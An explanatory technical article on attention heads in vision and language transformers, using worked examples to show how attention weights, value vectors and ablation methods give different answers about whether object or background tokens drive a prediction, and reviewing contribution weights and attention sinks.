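# Object and background tokens in attention heads: attention weights, value contributions and causal effects

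## How an attention head reads and writes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. A token is one position in that sequence, which can be a piece of text, a patch of an image, or a special position that corresponds to nothing in the input. Attention carries information between positions, and each layer performs it several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position it can draw on. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. People often display them as bright patches over a photograph or shaded words in a sentence to judge what a model relied on. But the head also transforms and copies information from each position. The weights don't show what it copies, and the model's output also depends on how later layers process that information.

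### From a photograph to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting an image into square patches. A photograph of a dog in a field, 224 pixels on a side, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed width. In the base model that width is also 768. The model then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's position in the sequence. At the start of training these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

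An extra token, called CLS (short for "class"), goes in front of the patches, and its starting vector is the same for every image. If the dog covers 40 patches, those 40 are object tokens and the other 156 are background tokens. These names refer only to places in the picture, not to what the vectors at those places come to contain.

The 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on every position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about the dog in the CLS vector must have come through attention, either directly from a dog patch or through another patch that received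 it in an earlier layer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the CLS vector and passes it to a classification head, which returns one score, called a logit, per class. The model does not use the final vectors at the 196 patch positions. A model trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 logits, which the softmax function converts to probabilities. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer for pre-training and a single linear layer for fine-tuning. The linear head is convenient for analysis because applying a linear map to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the outputs.

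### Language models and vision-language models

A language model has the same layers but a different beginning and end. Its tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2), and it has no CLS token. At every position, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one logit for each vocabulary entry, and these logits predict the next token. Attention is also causal, which means that a mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In a standard vision transformer, any patch can draw on any other. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that this can make the direction of information flow unclear.

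Vision-language models convert an image into a run of tokens and place them in the language model's sequence, ahead of the question. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple case in which the model receives an image with one main object and is asked to name that object in a single word. The model processes hundreds of image tokens, then the question, then a short marker that opens its own turn. The answer, such as "dog", comes from the logits at the last position. The text positions can draw on the whole image, but where the attention mask is fully causal, the vectors at image positions can't depend on the question because it comes later.

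A language model also has a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, which helps in interpreting its outputs. The closest equivalent for a vision transformer is its list of classes, which is a rough substitute. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

### The computation inside one head

This section follows what a single head in the base vision transformer does for the CLS token. The layer first normalises each vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. We write $x_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$, and $i$ for the position that receives the head's output, here the CLS token.

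The head multiplies $x_i$ by one learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and multiplies every $x_j$ by another to get keys, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Queries and keys are short vectors. With a width of 768 shared among 12 heads, each has 64 entries. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$, gives a score for position $j$. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

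$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the head's width, 64, and $n$ runs over every position that $i$ can draw on. If there were only three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Positions therefore compete. The weight on one patch can't rise unless the weight on others falls, and a head has no way to give low weights to everything.

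Next the head computes a value vector for each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, again with 64 entries, and averages the values using the attention weights. A last matrix, $W_O$, turns the 64-entry average back into a 768-entry vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Every step after the softmax is linear, so the whole head fits on one line:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

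- $o_i$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.
- $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, a single number.
- $x_j$ is the normalised residual vector at the source position $j$.
- $W_V$ (64 × 768) extracts the value vector from $x_j$.
- $W_O$ (768 × 64) maps the value vector back to the width of the residual stream.

Many papers treat vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices but doesn't change the computation. For example, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_j W_V W_O$. The formula also leaves out bias terms, which only some models have.

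The vector $W_O W_V x_j$ is what the head would add from position $j$ if the attention weight there were 1. Cunningham and Cirone (2026) call it the projected value vector in *Contribution Weights*. Multiplying it by the actual attention weight gives the value contribution of position $j$, and the head's output is the sum of these contributions over all positions.

Textbooks tend to describe the heads of a layer differently, concatenating their averaged values and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's averaged values by its block, and adding the results. We can therefore speak of what a single head writes and, by the formula above, what it writes from a single patch.

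### Where it reads and what it writes

The formula splits into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention weight. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in the projected value vector. Elhage and colleagues call these the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits. The query-key part sets where the head reads, and the output-value part sets what it writes as a result. ("Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for the matrix multiplications above.)

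The projected value vector depends only on the source position. If the CLS token and a grass patch both attend to the same dog patch through the same head, both receive the same vector from it, scaled by different attention weights. The query changes the weight but not the vector. Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this in a language model with only one attention layer. A head there may learn that "keep", earlier in the text, makes "mind" likely after "in" and "bay" likely after "at". What the head copies from "keep" has to favour both endings, whichever preposition attends to it. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

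They also offer a thought experiment to justify treating the parts separately. The model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinearity was in computing the attention weights, which determine where each head reads.

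Where a head reads and what it writes aren't completely separate in a trained model of ordinary depth. The same vector $x_j$ supplies both the key and the value, so a change to $x_j$ can affect both. What a head writes in one layer also becomes part of the queries and keys in the next, so it can alter where another head reads.

### The logit lens

A vector of 768 numbers means nothing to a human reader. The logit lens is a cheap way to translate it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, in a blog post called *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that the last step of the model, which converts a residual vector to logits, also gives sensible results on vectors from the middle of the network. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual vector at some position after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{LN}$ for the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. Then

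$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

The appendix to *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) derives this from the additive structure of the residual stream. The true logits come from $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers, and dropping those updates leaves the formula above. In GPT-2, the early layers often decode to nonsense, the middle ones to words that are the right part of speech, and the later ones to something close to the final prediction. In a sentence about GPT-3, after "model with 175", the lens gave "million" before the model's final prediction, a comma. The actual next word was "billion".

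As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could compute exactly the same function but rotate its vectors in every layer, and the logit lens would return gibberish. The post's explanation for why the lens works is that layers that only add to a running sum have little reason to change the coordinate system. Even so, the lens recovers only part of the information in a vector.

In a vision transformer, the classification head takes the place of $W_U$. Joseph applies it to every patch as though that patch were the CLS token, which gives a class prediction for each patch at each layer.

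All this decodes the vector stored at a position. People also use the lens for something else, which is to decode what a head writes from that position. Here the input is the value contribution, $a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, instead of the residual vector. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as direct logit attribution by source token. Its result for a chosen word or class $y$ is a single number,

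$$u_y \cdot \left(a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to $y$. This is the logit contribution of position $j$ through that head. A positive number means that the contribution pushes the logit for $y$ up. There is a wrinkle with normalisation, because the final $\mathrm{LN}$ divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector and not on any one piece of it. Ferrando and colleagues note that it becomes a linear map plus a constant once that standard deviation counts as fixed, and then the pieces add up properly. They add up to the model's actual logit only when position $i$ is the one that produces the answer, meaning the CLS token in a classifier or the last token in a language model.

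The two uses of the lens can give different words for the same patch. Decoding the vector stored at a grass position might return "grass", while decoding what some head writes from it returns "dog". The head applies $W_V$ and $W_O$ to the stored vector before writing, which can change the top word. Papers also apply the lens at levels in between. *Counting Circuits* (2026), for example, decodes the full output of one head in a vision-language model, using an extra learned map to translate it into the final layer's coordinates. This shows what the head wrote in total but not which patches it came from.

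### Three questions about a head

Where does the head attend? The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are the complete answer.

The value contributions measure what an attention head adds from each position, combining the attention weight with the length and direction of the projected value vector. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates how weight and contribution can differ with two heads that attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the correct answer is the name "Yuki". One gives the words a weight of 0.30 and contributes roughly nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while the other gives them a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

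Finding out what changes the output requires altering a part of the model or its input, running it again and comparing the results. Inspecting a single run is not enough, because a contribution that looks large may make no difference if other heads supply the same information. A component may also matter a good deal even when its contribution looks irrelevant. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) stresses that many components act through later components or by setting where later heads attend, so projecting their output straight to the vocabulary picks up only a side effect.

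An attention heat map shows only where a head attends. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) uses a typical method, which takes the weights that one head assigns from the CLS token to the patches and arranges them in the image's grid. For the dog in the field, this gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 weights. The calculation doesn't use $W_V$ or $W_O$, so two heads with identical attention weights would produce the same map, bright over the dog, even if they added entirely different vectors to the CLS token.

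## Why a head can attend to an object and write from the background

An attention head multiplies the weight on each position by that position's projected value vector. The two can vary separately, so the weight alone does not give the size of the position's contribution, though papers often treat it as if it did. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), which works with vision-language models, takes a higher weight on the image tokens to mean that they contribute more. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) describes the weight as quantifying what one token contributes to another's updated vector.

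Take the dog in the field again, with its 40 object patches and 156 background patches. Suppose that a head, working for the CLS token, gives the object patches a total weight of 0.60 and the background patches 0.40, with nothing left for the CLS token itself. Write

$$s_j = u_{\text{dog}} \cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

for the amount that position $j$ would add to the "dog" logit if its weight were 1. Its actual logit contribution is $a_j s_j$. Now let every object patch have a score of 0.2 and every background patch a score of 2.0. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy:

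$$0.60 \times 0.2 = 0.12 \qquad\qquad 0.40 \times 2.0 = 0.80$$

The head adds 0.92 to the "dog" logit, and 87% of that comes from the background. Its attention map would still be brightest over the dog. If the head spreads its weight evenly within each region, each object patch gets 0.015, nearly six times as much as each background patch, which gets about 0.0026.

A tenfold difference in scores is more than the example needs. Let $A_O$ and $A_B$ be the total weights on object and background, and $\bar{s}_O$ and $\bar{s}_B$ the average scores in each region, weighted by attention. The ratio of the two contributions is then

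$$\frac{C_B}{C_O} = \frac{A_B}{A_O} \times \frac{\bar{s}_B}{\bar{s}_O}$$

If the object's attention weight is 0.60, the background's is 0.40, and the scores are positive, the background contributes more when its average score is over 1.5 times the object's. If the two averages are equal, the second fraction is 1 and the group with more attention contributes more. Gema and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method, showing that comparing contributions reduces to comparing attention when a head's projected values score the same on the answer at every position.

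### What can go wrong with the object's values

A dot product depends on length and direction, so the score also splits into factors:

$$s_j = \|u_{\text{dog}}\| \; \|W_O W_V x_j\| \; \cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the projected value vector and the "dog" direction. The object can lose out through either the length or the angle.

A large attention weight adds little to a head's output if the projected value vector is short. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with a diagram of a head in which one position has a large weight but adds almost nothing because its value vector is tiny, while another adds a lot because its value vector is long. Short value vectors may be useful to a model. A head can't give low weights to every position, so it comes closest to doing nothing when it attends to a position with a short value vector.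 The well-known cases are attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention on almost any input. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) found that their attention scores contrast sharply with the lengths of their value vectors.

The projected value can also be long but point in a different direction from "dog". If it is at right angles to the "dog" direction, it adds nothing directly to the "dog" logit, and if the angle is more than 90 degrees, it lowers the logit. The head might be writing information about the dog's outline or location that a later layer uses.

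Whether a head "writes from the background" can depend on whether we measure its whole output or one direction in it, so any claim about contribution has to specify which is meant. Suppose the "dog" direction has length 1, and the object patches all have the same projected value, of length 5, with a score of only 0.2 along that direction. The background patches also share a projected value, of length 2, which points straight along the "dog" direction. With attention weights of 0.60 on the object and 0.40 on the background, the object adds a vector of length 0.60 × 5 = 3.0 and the background adds one of length 0.40 × 2 = 0.8. Most of the head's output therefore comes from the object. Along the "dog" direction, however, the object adds only 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the background contributes 0.80 of the total 0.92, or 87%.

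Cunningham and Cirone measured how strongly these factors correlate in a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used the direction of the attention layer's output instead of the direction of a word, and correlated the logarithms of the factors over all heads and layers. Attention weight had a correlation of −0.29 with the relative length of the projected value and 0.15 with the size of the cosine. So a position with a high weight tended to have a somewhat shorter value, and its weight was only weakly related to its direction. They tested one model on 32 short sequences of text, and the figures may differ in a vision transformer, but the results show that the factors do not always rise together in a trained model.

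Object values can also cancel one another. Suppose the object's attention weight is split evenly, with 0.30 on patches that score +3 and 0.30 on patches that score −3. Both halves have high attention and strong values, but their contributions of +0.90 and −0.90 sum to zero. Cancellation also makes percentages awkward. If the background adds 0.80, the total is 0.80, and the object's positive half supplies 112% of it. The 87% in the main example is easy to interpret only because all the contributions there have the same sign.

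### How small background weights add up

The background has two advantages. It usually has more patches, and its values may simply be stronger.

An attention weight of 0.0026 looks like zero on a heat map, but 156 such weights add up to 0.40. Gema and colleagues give a more lopsided example, with illustrative numbers, in which a language model must find a 12-token passage in a context of 3,000 tokens. Through one head, the 12 tokens add 4.7 to the logit of the correct answer and the other 2,988 add 58.3. The passage contributes about 20 times as much per token, but 93% of the head's total contribution comes from elsewhere. Gema and colleagues compare the passage with an average stretch of 12 other tokens, which contributes only 0.23, because they want to find heads that retrieve from that passage in particular. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show where most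 of the head's total comes from.

Small contributions add up only if they point in roughly the same direction. Take $n$ projected values of length 1, where each pair has a cosine of $c$. Their plain average has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c}$$

For 156 unrelated vectors, with $c = 0$, this is 0.08, so the vectors almost cancel. With $c = 0.2$ it is 0.45. Cunningham and Cirone found an average cosine of about 0.2 between the projected values of different tokens, excluding the first token in the sequence. They argue that this shared direction lets many weak weights accumulate and bias a head's output, even when none of the tokens is very relevant to the query. A mild resemblance between grass patches would be enough to produce the same effect in the dog photograph.

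The number of background patches doesn't fully explain the main example, because each background patch also contributes more (about 0.0051) than each object patch (0.0030). The background's score of 2.0 could come from projected values that are ten times as long as the object's and point the same way, or from values of equal length with a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the object. The logit contribution is the same in both cases, but a measure that uses length and ignores direction would detect only the first.

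A few positions can also have a large effect on the prediction. In their object-naming task, Kim and colleagues found that the prediction depended on some of the tokens in the object's region together with a few background tokens, and that many tokens with high attention weren't needed.

### Three meanings of "driven by the background"

All the arithmetic so far concerns which positions supply the values that the head adds up to form its output. Calling a head "driven by the background" could mean that these values come from background positions, that the background controls where the head attends, or that information from the background has ended up in the object's own vectors. Any one of these can be true of a head without the others.

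To see background control of attention by itself, change the example so that the background patches write nothing. Let their projected values be zero and let the object patches score 2.0. With an object weight of 0.60, the head adds 1.20 to the "dog" logit, all of it from the dog. Now raise every background patch's score before the softmax by 1 and leave the object's scores alone. The object's total weight falls to

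$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.40\,e} \approx 0.36$$

and the contribution to 0.71. The background has changed the output substantially without supplying any of it. It can also act through the query, since earlier layers may have written background information into the CLS vector.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every position's score leaves them unchanged. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses this fact to simplify its analysis of a one-layer vision transformer. It splits each score into several terms and discards those that are constant across source positions, which leaves two. The first depends on the vectors at both the query and source positions. The second depends only on the source position's vector, so it gives the same preferences whatever the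 query. In the model's four heads, the standard deviation of the first term was between 76% and 91% of that of the full score. The second term included a horizontal gradient, which can favour one side of the image regardless of what the CLS token contains.

The remaining meaning concerns the information that earlier layers have already moved between positions. By the middle of the network, the vector at a dog patch may contain a good deal of information about the field, and the vector at a grass patch a good deal about the dog. If the grass vectors do contain information about the dog, the 0.80 in the example comes from background positions but depends on the dog's pixels, and painting over the dog might remove it. The head formula doesn't show this dependence, because it starts from the vectors $x_j$ as they arrive at the layer.

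*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) provides some evidence of such a transfer. It scores the patches of a base vision transformer trained on ImageNet by how strongly their features correlate with the CLS token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the input image, even when they made up more than half of all patches, did not reduce accuracy and could raise it by 1.2%, whereas masking the lowest-scoring ones cut it by up to 60%. The paper infers that training has led the model to spread foreground information into the background.

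That reading is plausible, and it fits other findings that models use background positions to store information about the whole image. However, the masking result alone shows only that the model can do without the background's pixels. A position with masked pixels is still in the sequence, where it can receive information about the dog and pass it on, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model needs the vectors there.

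The apparent content of a position's vector is also weak evidence of what determines the answer. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the output head to individual patches and compared the average score for the correct class inside and outside the object. In CLIP and similar models, which learn to match images with captions, the background usually scored higher. In most of the classifiers they tested, including several of the same size as the one in the masking study, the object scored higher. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement, since a high class logit and a strong correlation with the CLS token are different properties.

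They then proved that the ordering can be arbitrary. Their toy transformer has one attention layer, whose value matrix is the identity matrix scaled in proportion to a constant $\alpha$. They chose the other weights so that the CLS token gives the same logits, those of the best possible classifier, whenever $\alpha$ is positive or at most −1. On average, object patches score higher on the correct class when $\alpha$ is positive, and background patches do when it is −1 or below. The difference approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows large in either direction. Training on the logits can't distinguish between these versions. The proof covers a one-dimensional "image" with a single object patch and doesn't predict what a real model will learn, but it shows that "the background decodes to dog" doesn't in general imply "the background decides that this is a dog".

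### What happens when the background is removed

The background contributes 0.80 to the "dog" logit, but removing it may lower the logit by a different amount, depending on the method of removal.

One method keeps the attention weights unchanged and sets the background's value contributions to zero. The head then adds 0.12 instead of 0.92, a drop of 0.80, as expected. Another method blocks attention to the background by setting its scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The background weights become zero, but the softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to 1, so the object's total weight rises from 0.60 to 1. The head now adds 1 × 0.2 = 0.20, which is 0.72 less than the original 0.92. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of blocking as equivalent to setting the blocked weights and values to zero. That is right for the blocked positions, but it omits the increase in the weights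 on the other positions.

The difference between 0.80 and 0.72 looks like a detail. It is larger in principle, as the general formula for the cost with rescaling shows:

$$(A_O \bar{s}_O + A_B \bar{s}_B) - \bar{s}_O = A_B\,(\bar{s}_B - \bar{s}_O)$$

The effect of blocking the background depends on how much higher its values score than the object's. If both regions scored 2.0, the background would contribute 0.80 out of 2.00, but blocking it would not change the total, because the object would take over its weight and contribute the same 0.80. In the original example, blocking the object raises the background's weight to 1 and the head's contribution to "dog" from 0.92 to 2.00. The dog patches were adding 0.12 to the "dog" logit, but someone who saw only this increase might conclude that they were suppressing it.

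| Change to the head | Contribution to "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0 |
| Background contributions set to zero, weights unchanged | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| Background blocked, object weights rescaled to 1 | 0.20 | −0.72 |
| Object contributions set to zero, weights unchanged | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Object blocked, background weights rescaled to 1 | 2.00 | +1.08 |

These figures are direct effects, calculated from the head's output straight to the logit, with the final normalisation held fixed and any changes in later layers ignored. If later layers respond to the first removal by restoring 0.50 of the lost 0.80, the model's "dog" logit falls by only 0.30. This is the removal's total effect, while its direct effect is still 0.80.

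Zero is also only one possible replacement for the background's contribution. A model may never produce a zero contribution from the background in normal use, so setting it to zero can give later layers inputs unlike those they usually receive. Kim and colleagues substitute averages for this reason. But substituting an average tests only whether the contribution's variation between images matters. Suppose the background adds 0.80 to the "dog" logit on every image, whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Its mean is then 0.80, so replacing the contribution with its mean changes nothing. This constant can't help to separate dogs from cats, but setting it to zero would still lower the logit by 0.80 and might change the predicted class, because training fitted the rest of the model with that constant in place.

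The effect measured by mean replacement also depends on which images are averaged. Suppose the background adds 0.80 to the "dog" logit on dog photographs and 0.20 on cat photographs. The mean over an equal mix of the two is 0.50, so mean replacement lowers the logit by 0.30 on a dog photograph. If only dog photographs are averaged, the mean is 0.80 and the measured effect is zero.

Anyone making a causal claim about the background therefore has to specify which quantity was changed, whether the other weights could adjust, and what replaced the original value. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) explicitly uses the average length of a head's output vectors as the head's "contribution value" and measures the head's causal contribution separately, by setting its output to zero.

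The term "mean ablation" may not be specific enough for Gema and colleagues' intervention, which averages the head's query. The head then spreads its attention almost uniformly, but its value vectors and output matrix don't change. When they did this to heads that contributed to the correct answer mostly from outside the relevant passage, retrieval stayed close to its normal level. However, a head that already writes a little from everywhere might still write much the same thing after this intervention. The result is therefore good evidence that retrieval doesn't depend on those heads attending selectively, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on what they write.

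## Measures that include the value vectors, and attention sinks

The simplest way to correct an attention map is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector that it scales. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this for language models. Write $p_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for the projected value vector at position $j$, and $\|\cdot\|$ for a vector's length, which the literature calls its norm. Their measure is the length of the value contribution:

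$$\|a_{ij}\,p_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|p_j\|$$

They tried it on BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each one. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these separators received very large attention weights, and that changing the weights did not affect the words BERT predicted. They guessed that a head attends to a separator when the passage contains nothing relevant to that head, and that this attention has no effect.

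Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators with larger attention weights tended to have shorter projected value vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. For separators, the weight and the length largely cancel, so their contributions were generally small.

In BERT, a word's frequency had almost no correlation with its attention weight (0.06), but rarer words tended to have longer projected value vectors (0.75). Common words like "the" therefore contribute less because their projected value vectors are shorter, which an attention map doesn't show.

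Length ignores direction, however, so two contributions that cancel each other out can both score highly.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone add direction by asking how far each value contribution extends along the head's output. Their contribution weight for position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}\,p_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. Writing the dot product as two lengths and a cosine splits this into three factors:

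$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\|p_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, p_j)$$

The factors are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two.

The contribution weights for one query sum to 1. The value contributions add up to $o_i$, so their dot products with $o_i$ add up to $o_i \cdot o_i = \|o_i\|^2$, which is the denominator. Unlike attention weights, contribution weights can be negative or greater than 1. Suppose a head's output comes from two positions, one with a contribution of length 3 and the other with a contribution of length 1 in the opposite direction. The output has length 2, and the contribution weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The negative weight shows that the second contribution points against the output. The length measure would give 3 and 1, which doesn't show that the contributions point in opposite directions.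 A contribution weight near zero can mean that the contribution is tiny or that it is at right angles to the output.

A version for a whole attention layer replaces $o_i$ with the sum of all the heads' outputs. Its weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions together, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small total weight.

Direction mattered more than length for most tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights among tokens after the first. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, and using the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%, while length and cosine together explained 73%.

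### Testing the measures by removing tokens

A measure of importance should predict the effect of removing important tokens. Cunningham and Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using mathematical word problems and educational web pages. They compared four measures: attention weight, attention weight times value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the layer-wide contribution weight.

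For each head, they averaged a token's score over the positions that could attend to it and ranked the tokens by this average. They then set the projected values of the top or bottom fraction to zero in every layer, without rescaling the attention weights, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. If the ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it little.

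Contribution weights did best on both counts, for all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. Including length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and including direction helped most. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone also removed low-ranked tokens while the model answered exam questions (MMLU), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense puzzles (Winogrande). Accuracy stayed at its original level up to a higher removal rate with contribution weights than with the other measures. They plot all these results as curves and give no table of the differences.

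The test suits the measure, since it deletes the same vector that the contribution weight projects onto the output. The result still wasn't guaranteed, because perplexity depends on what later layers do with the altered output, and a contribution weight describes only one layer.

A bigger complication is that the main comparison excluded attention sinks. Cunningham and Cirone did not remove any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector of the beginning-of-sequence token, the special token placed before the text. They argued that removing these tokens, which carry no meaning, would distort a test of which meaningful tokens matter.

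In an appendix that gives results with sinks included, removing the top tokens by attention weight made the models collapse immediately, because those tokens included the sinks. Contribution weights rank sinks lower, and removing the top tokens by contribution made the models deteriorate more gradually. Cunningham and Cirone count this in favour of contribution weights. But under their own rule for the test, a larger rise in perplexity means a better ranking, so attention weights did better here. Contribution weights seem to be the better guide to which words a prediction draws on, but attention weights correctly give high ranks to some positions that the model can't do without.

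Removing the lowest-ranked tokens revealed the opposite error in most of the measures, which ranked some of Qwen3-8B's several sinks as unimportant. The model's performance fell early, when those sinks were removed.

### Why softmax favours sinks

Attention weights have to sum to 1, even when no position holds anything relevant to a head. Suppose 100 tokens all have a score of 0. Softmax gives each of them 1%, and the head writes the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors. If one more token has a score of 8, it gets 97% of the weight, since $e^8$ is about 2,981. If that token's value vector is short, the head writes almost nothing.

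The head can still work under this arrangement when something relevant appears. If a token with a score of 11 is added, it gets 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for the sink and all the other tokens. The sink therefore works like a threshold that other tokens must exceed.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes sinks as the way trained models compensate for softmax attention's inability to abstain. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a built-in alternative, an extra learned score in each head's softmax. This score receives some of the attention weight but has no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than 1.

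In a language model with causal attention, the first token is a natural sink because every later position can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink as a token that gets a large weight but contributes little meaning or information relevant to the task.

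### Do sinks absorb attention or suppress information?

On the usual account, a sink is passive because its value vector is short. Weight placed on it adds little to the head's output, which shrinks towards zero as the sink's weight approaches 1. The BERT results fit this account, and so do the averages for LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the first token received 71% of the attention but contributed only 14% of the attention layers' output. In the smaller LLaMA-1B, the figures were 63% and 24%.

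Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks cancel some of the output that builds up from many small weights, as well as taking weight away from other tokens. They found that the first token's projected value points partly against the direction that ordinary tokens' values share, with an average cosine of about −0.2 to those values, so attending to it would offset part of what those tokens add.

Their model of this treats the head's output as a mixture of two vectors. Let $a$ be the sink's attention weight, $p_1$ its projected value, $r$ the length of the weighted average of the other projected values, and $g$ the dot product of that average with $p_1$. Then

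$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{a^2\|p_1\|^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2 r^2}$$

If $g$ is negative, the middle term shortens the output. For example, if the sink's value vector has length 0.3, the average of the other value vectors has length 1, and the cosine between the two is −0.2, then $g = -0.06$. The output has length 0.30 when all the weight is on the sink, but it is shortest, at 0.27, when the sink's weight is about 0.88. Cunningham and Cirone found that heads' outputs were shortest at sink weights well below 1, and they attribute this to the opposition between the vectors.

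That curve is weak evidence for opposition, though. If the two vectors in the example were at right angles, the minimum would still come before 1, at a weight of about 0.92 and a length of 0.29. The curve has this shape mostly because mixing two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter result. The measured cosines are better evidence for opposition.

They also scaled the first token's value vector down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B while the model processed 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the strictest version of the passive account, in which the vector does nothing, is wrong for this model. The rise doesn't establish why the vector matters. Later layers may simply have adapted in training to a small, fairly constant addition from the sink, whatever its direction. Replacing the vector with one of the same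 length in another direction would help to show whether the direction matters.

Setting the sink's value to zero gives more direct evidence of cancellation. Before this change, heads with short outputs wrote vectors that were perpendicular to the ordinary tokens' shared direction or slightly opposed to it. Afterward, the same heads' outputs moved into the range of directions occupied by 90% of ordinary values, as expected if the sink had been cancelling the part those values share.

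In both accounts, attending to a sink keeps a head's output small. They differ on whether the sink's own vector contributes to this, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B it probably does.

### Sinks in the background of an image

Vision-language models also have sinks among their image tokens. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the same few image positions whether it was processing "knife" or "cup", although these positions were unrelated to either word. At these positions, the residual vector had extreme values in the same two entries as at the beginning-of-sequence token. Kang and colleagues therefore defined visual sinks by the size of these entries, without using attention weights.

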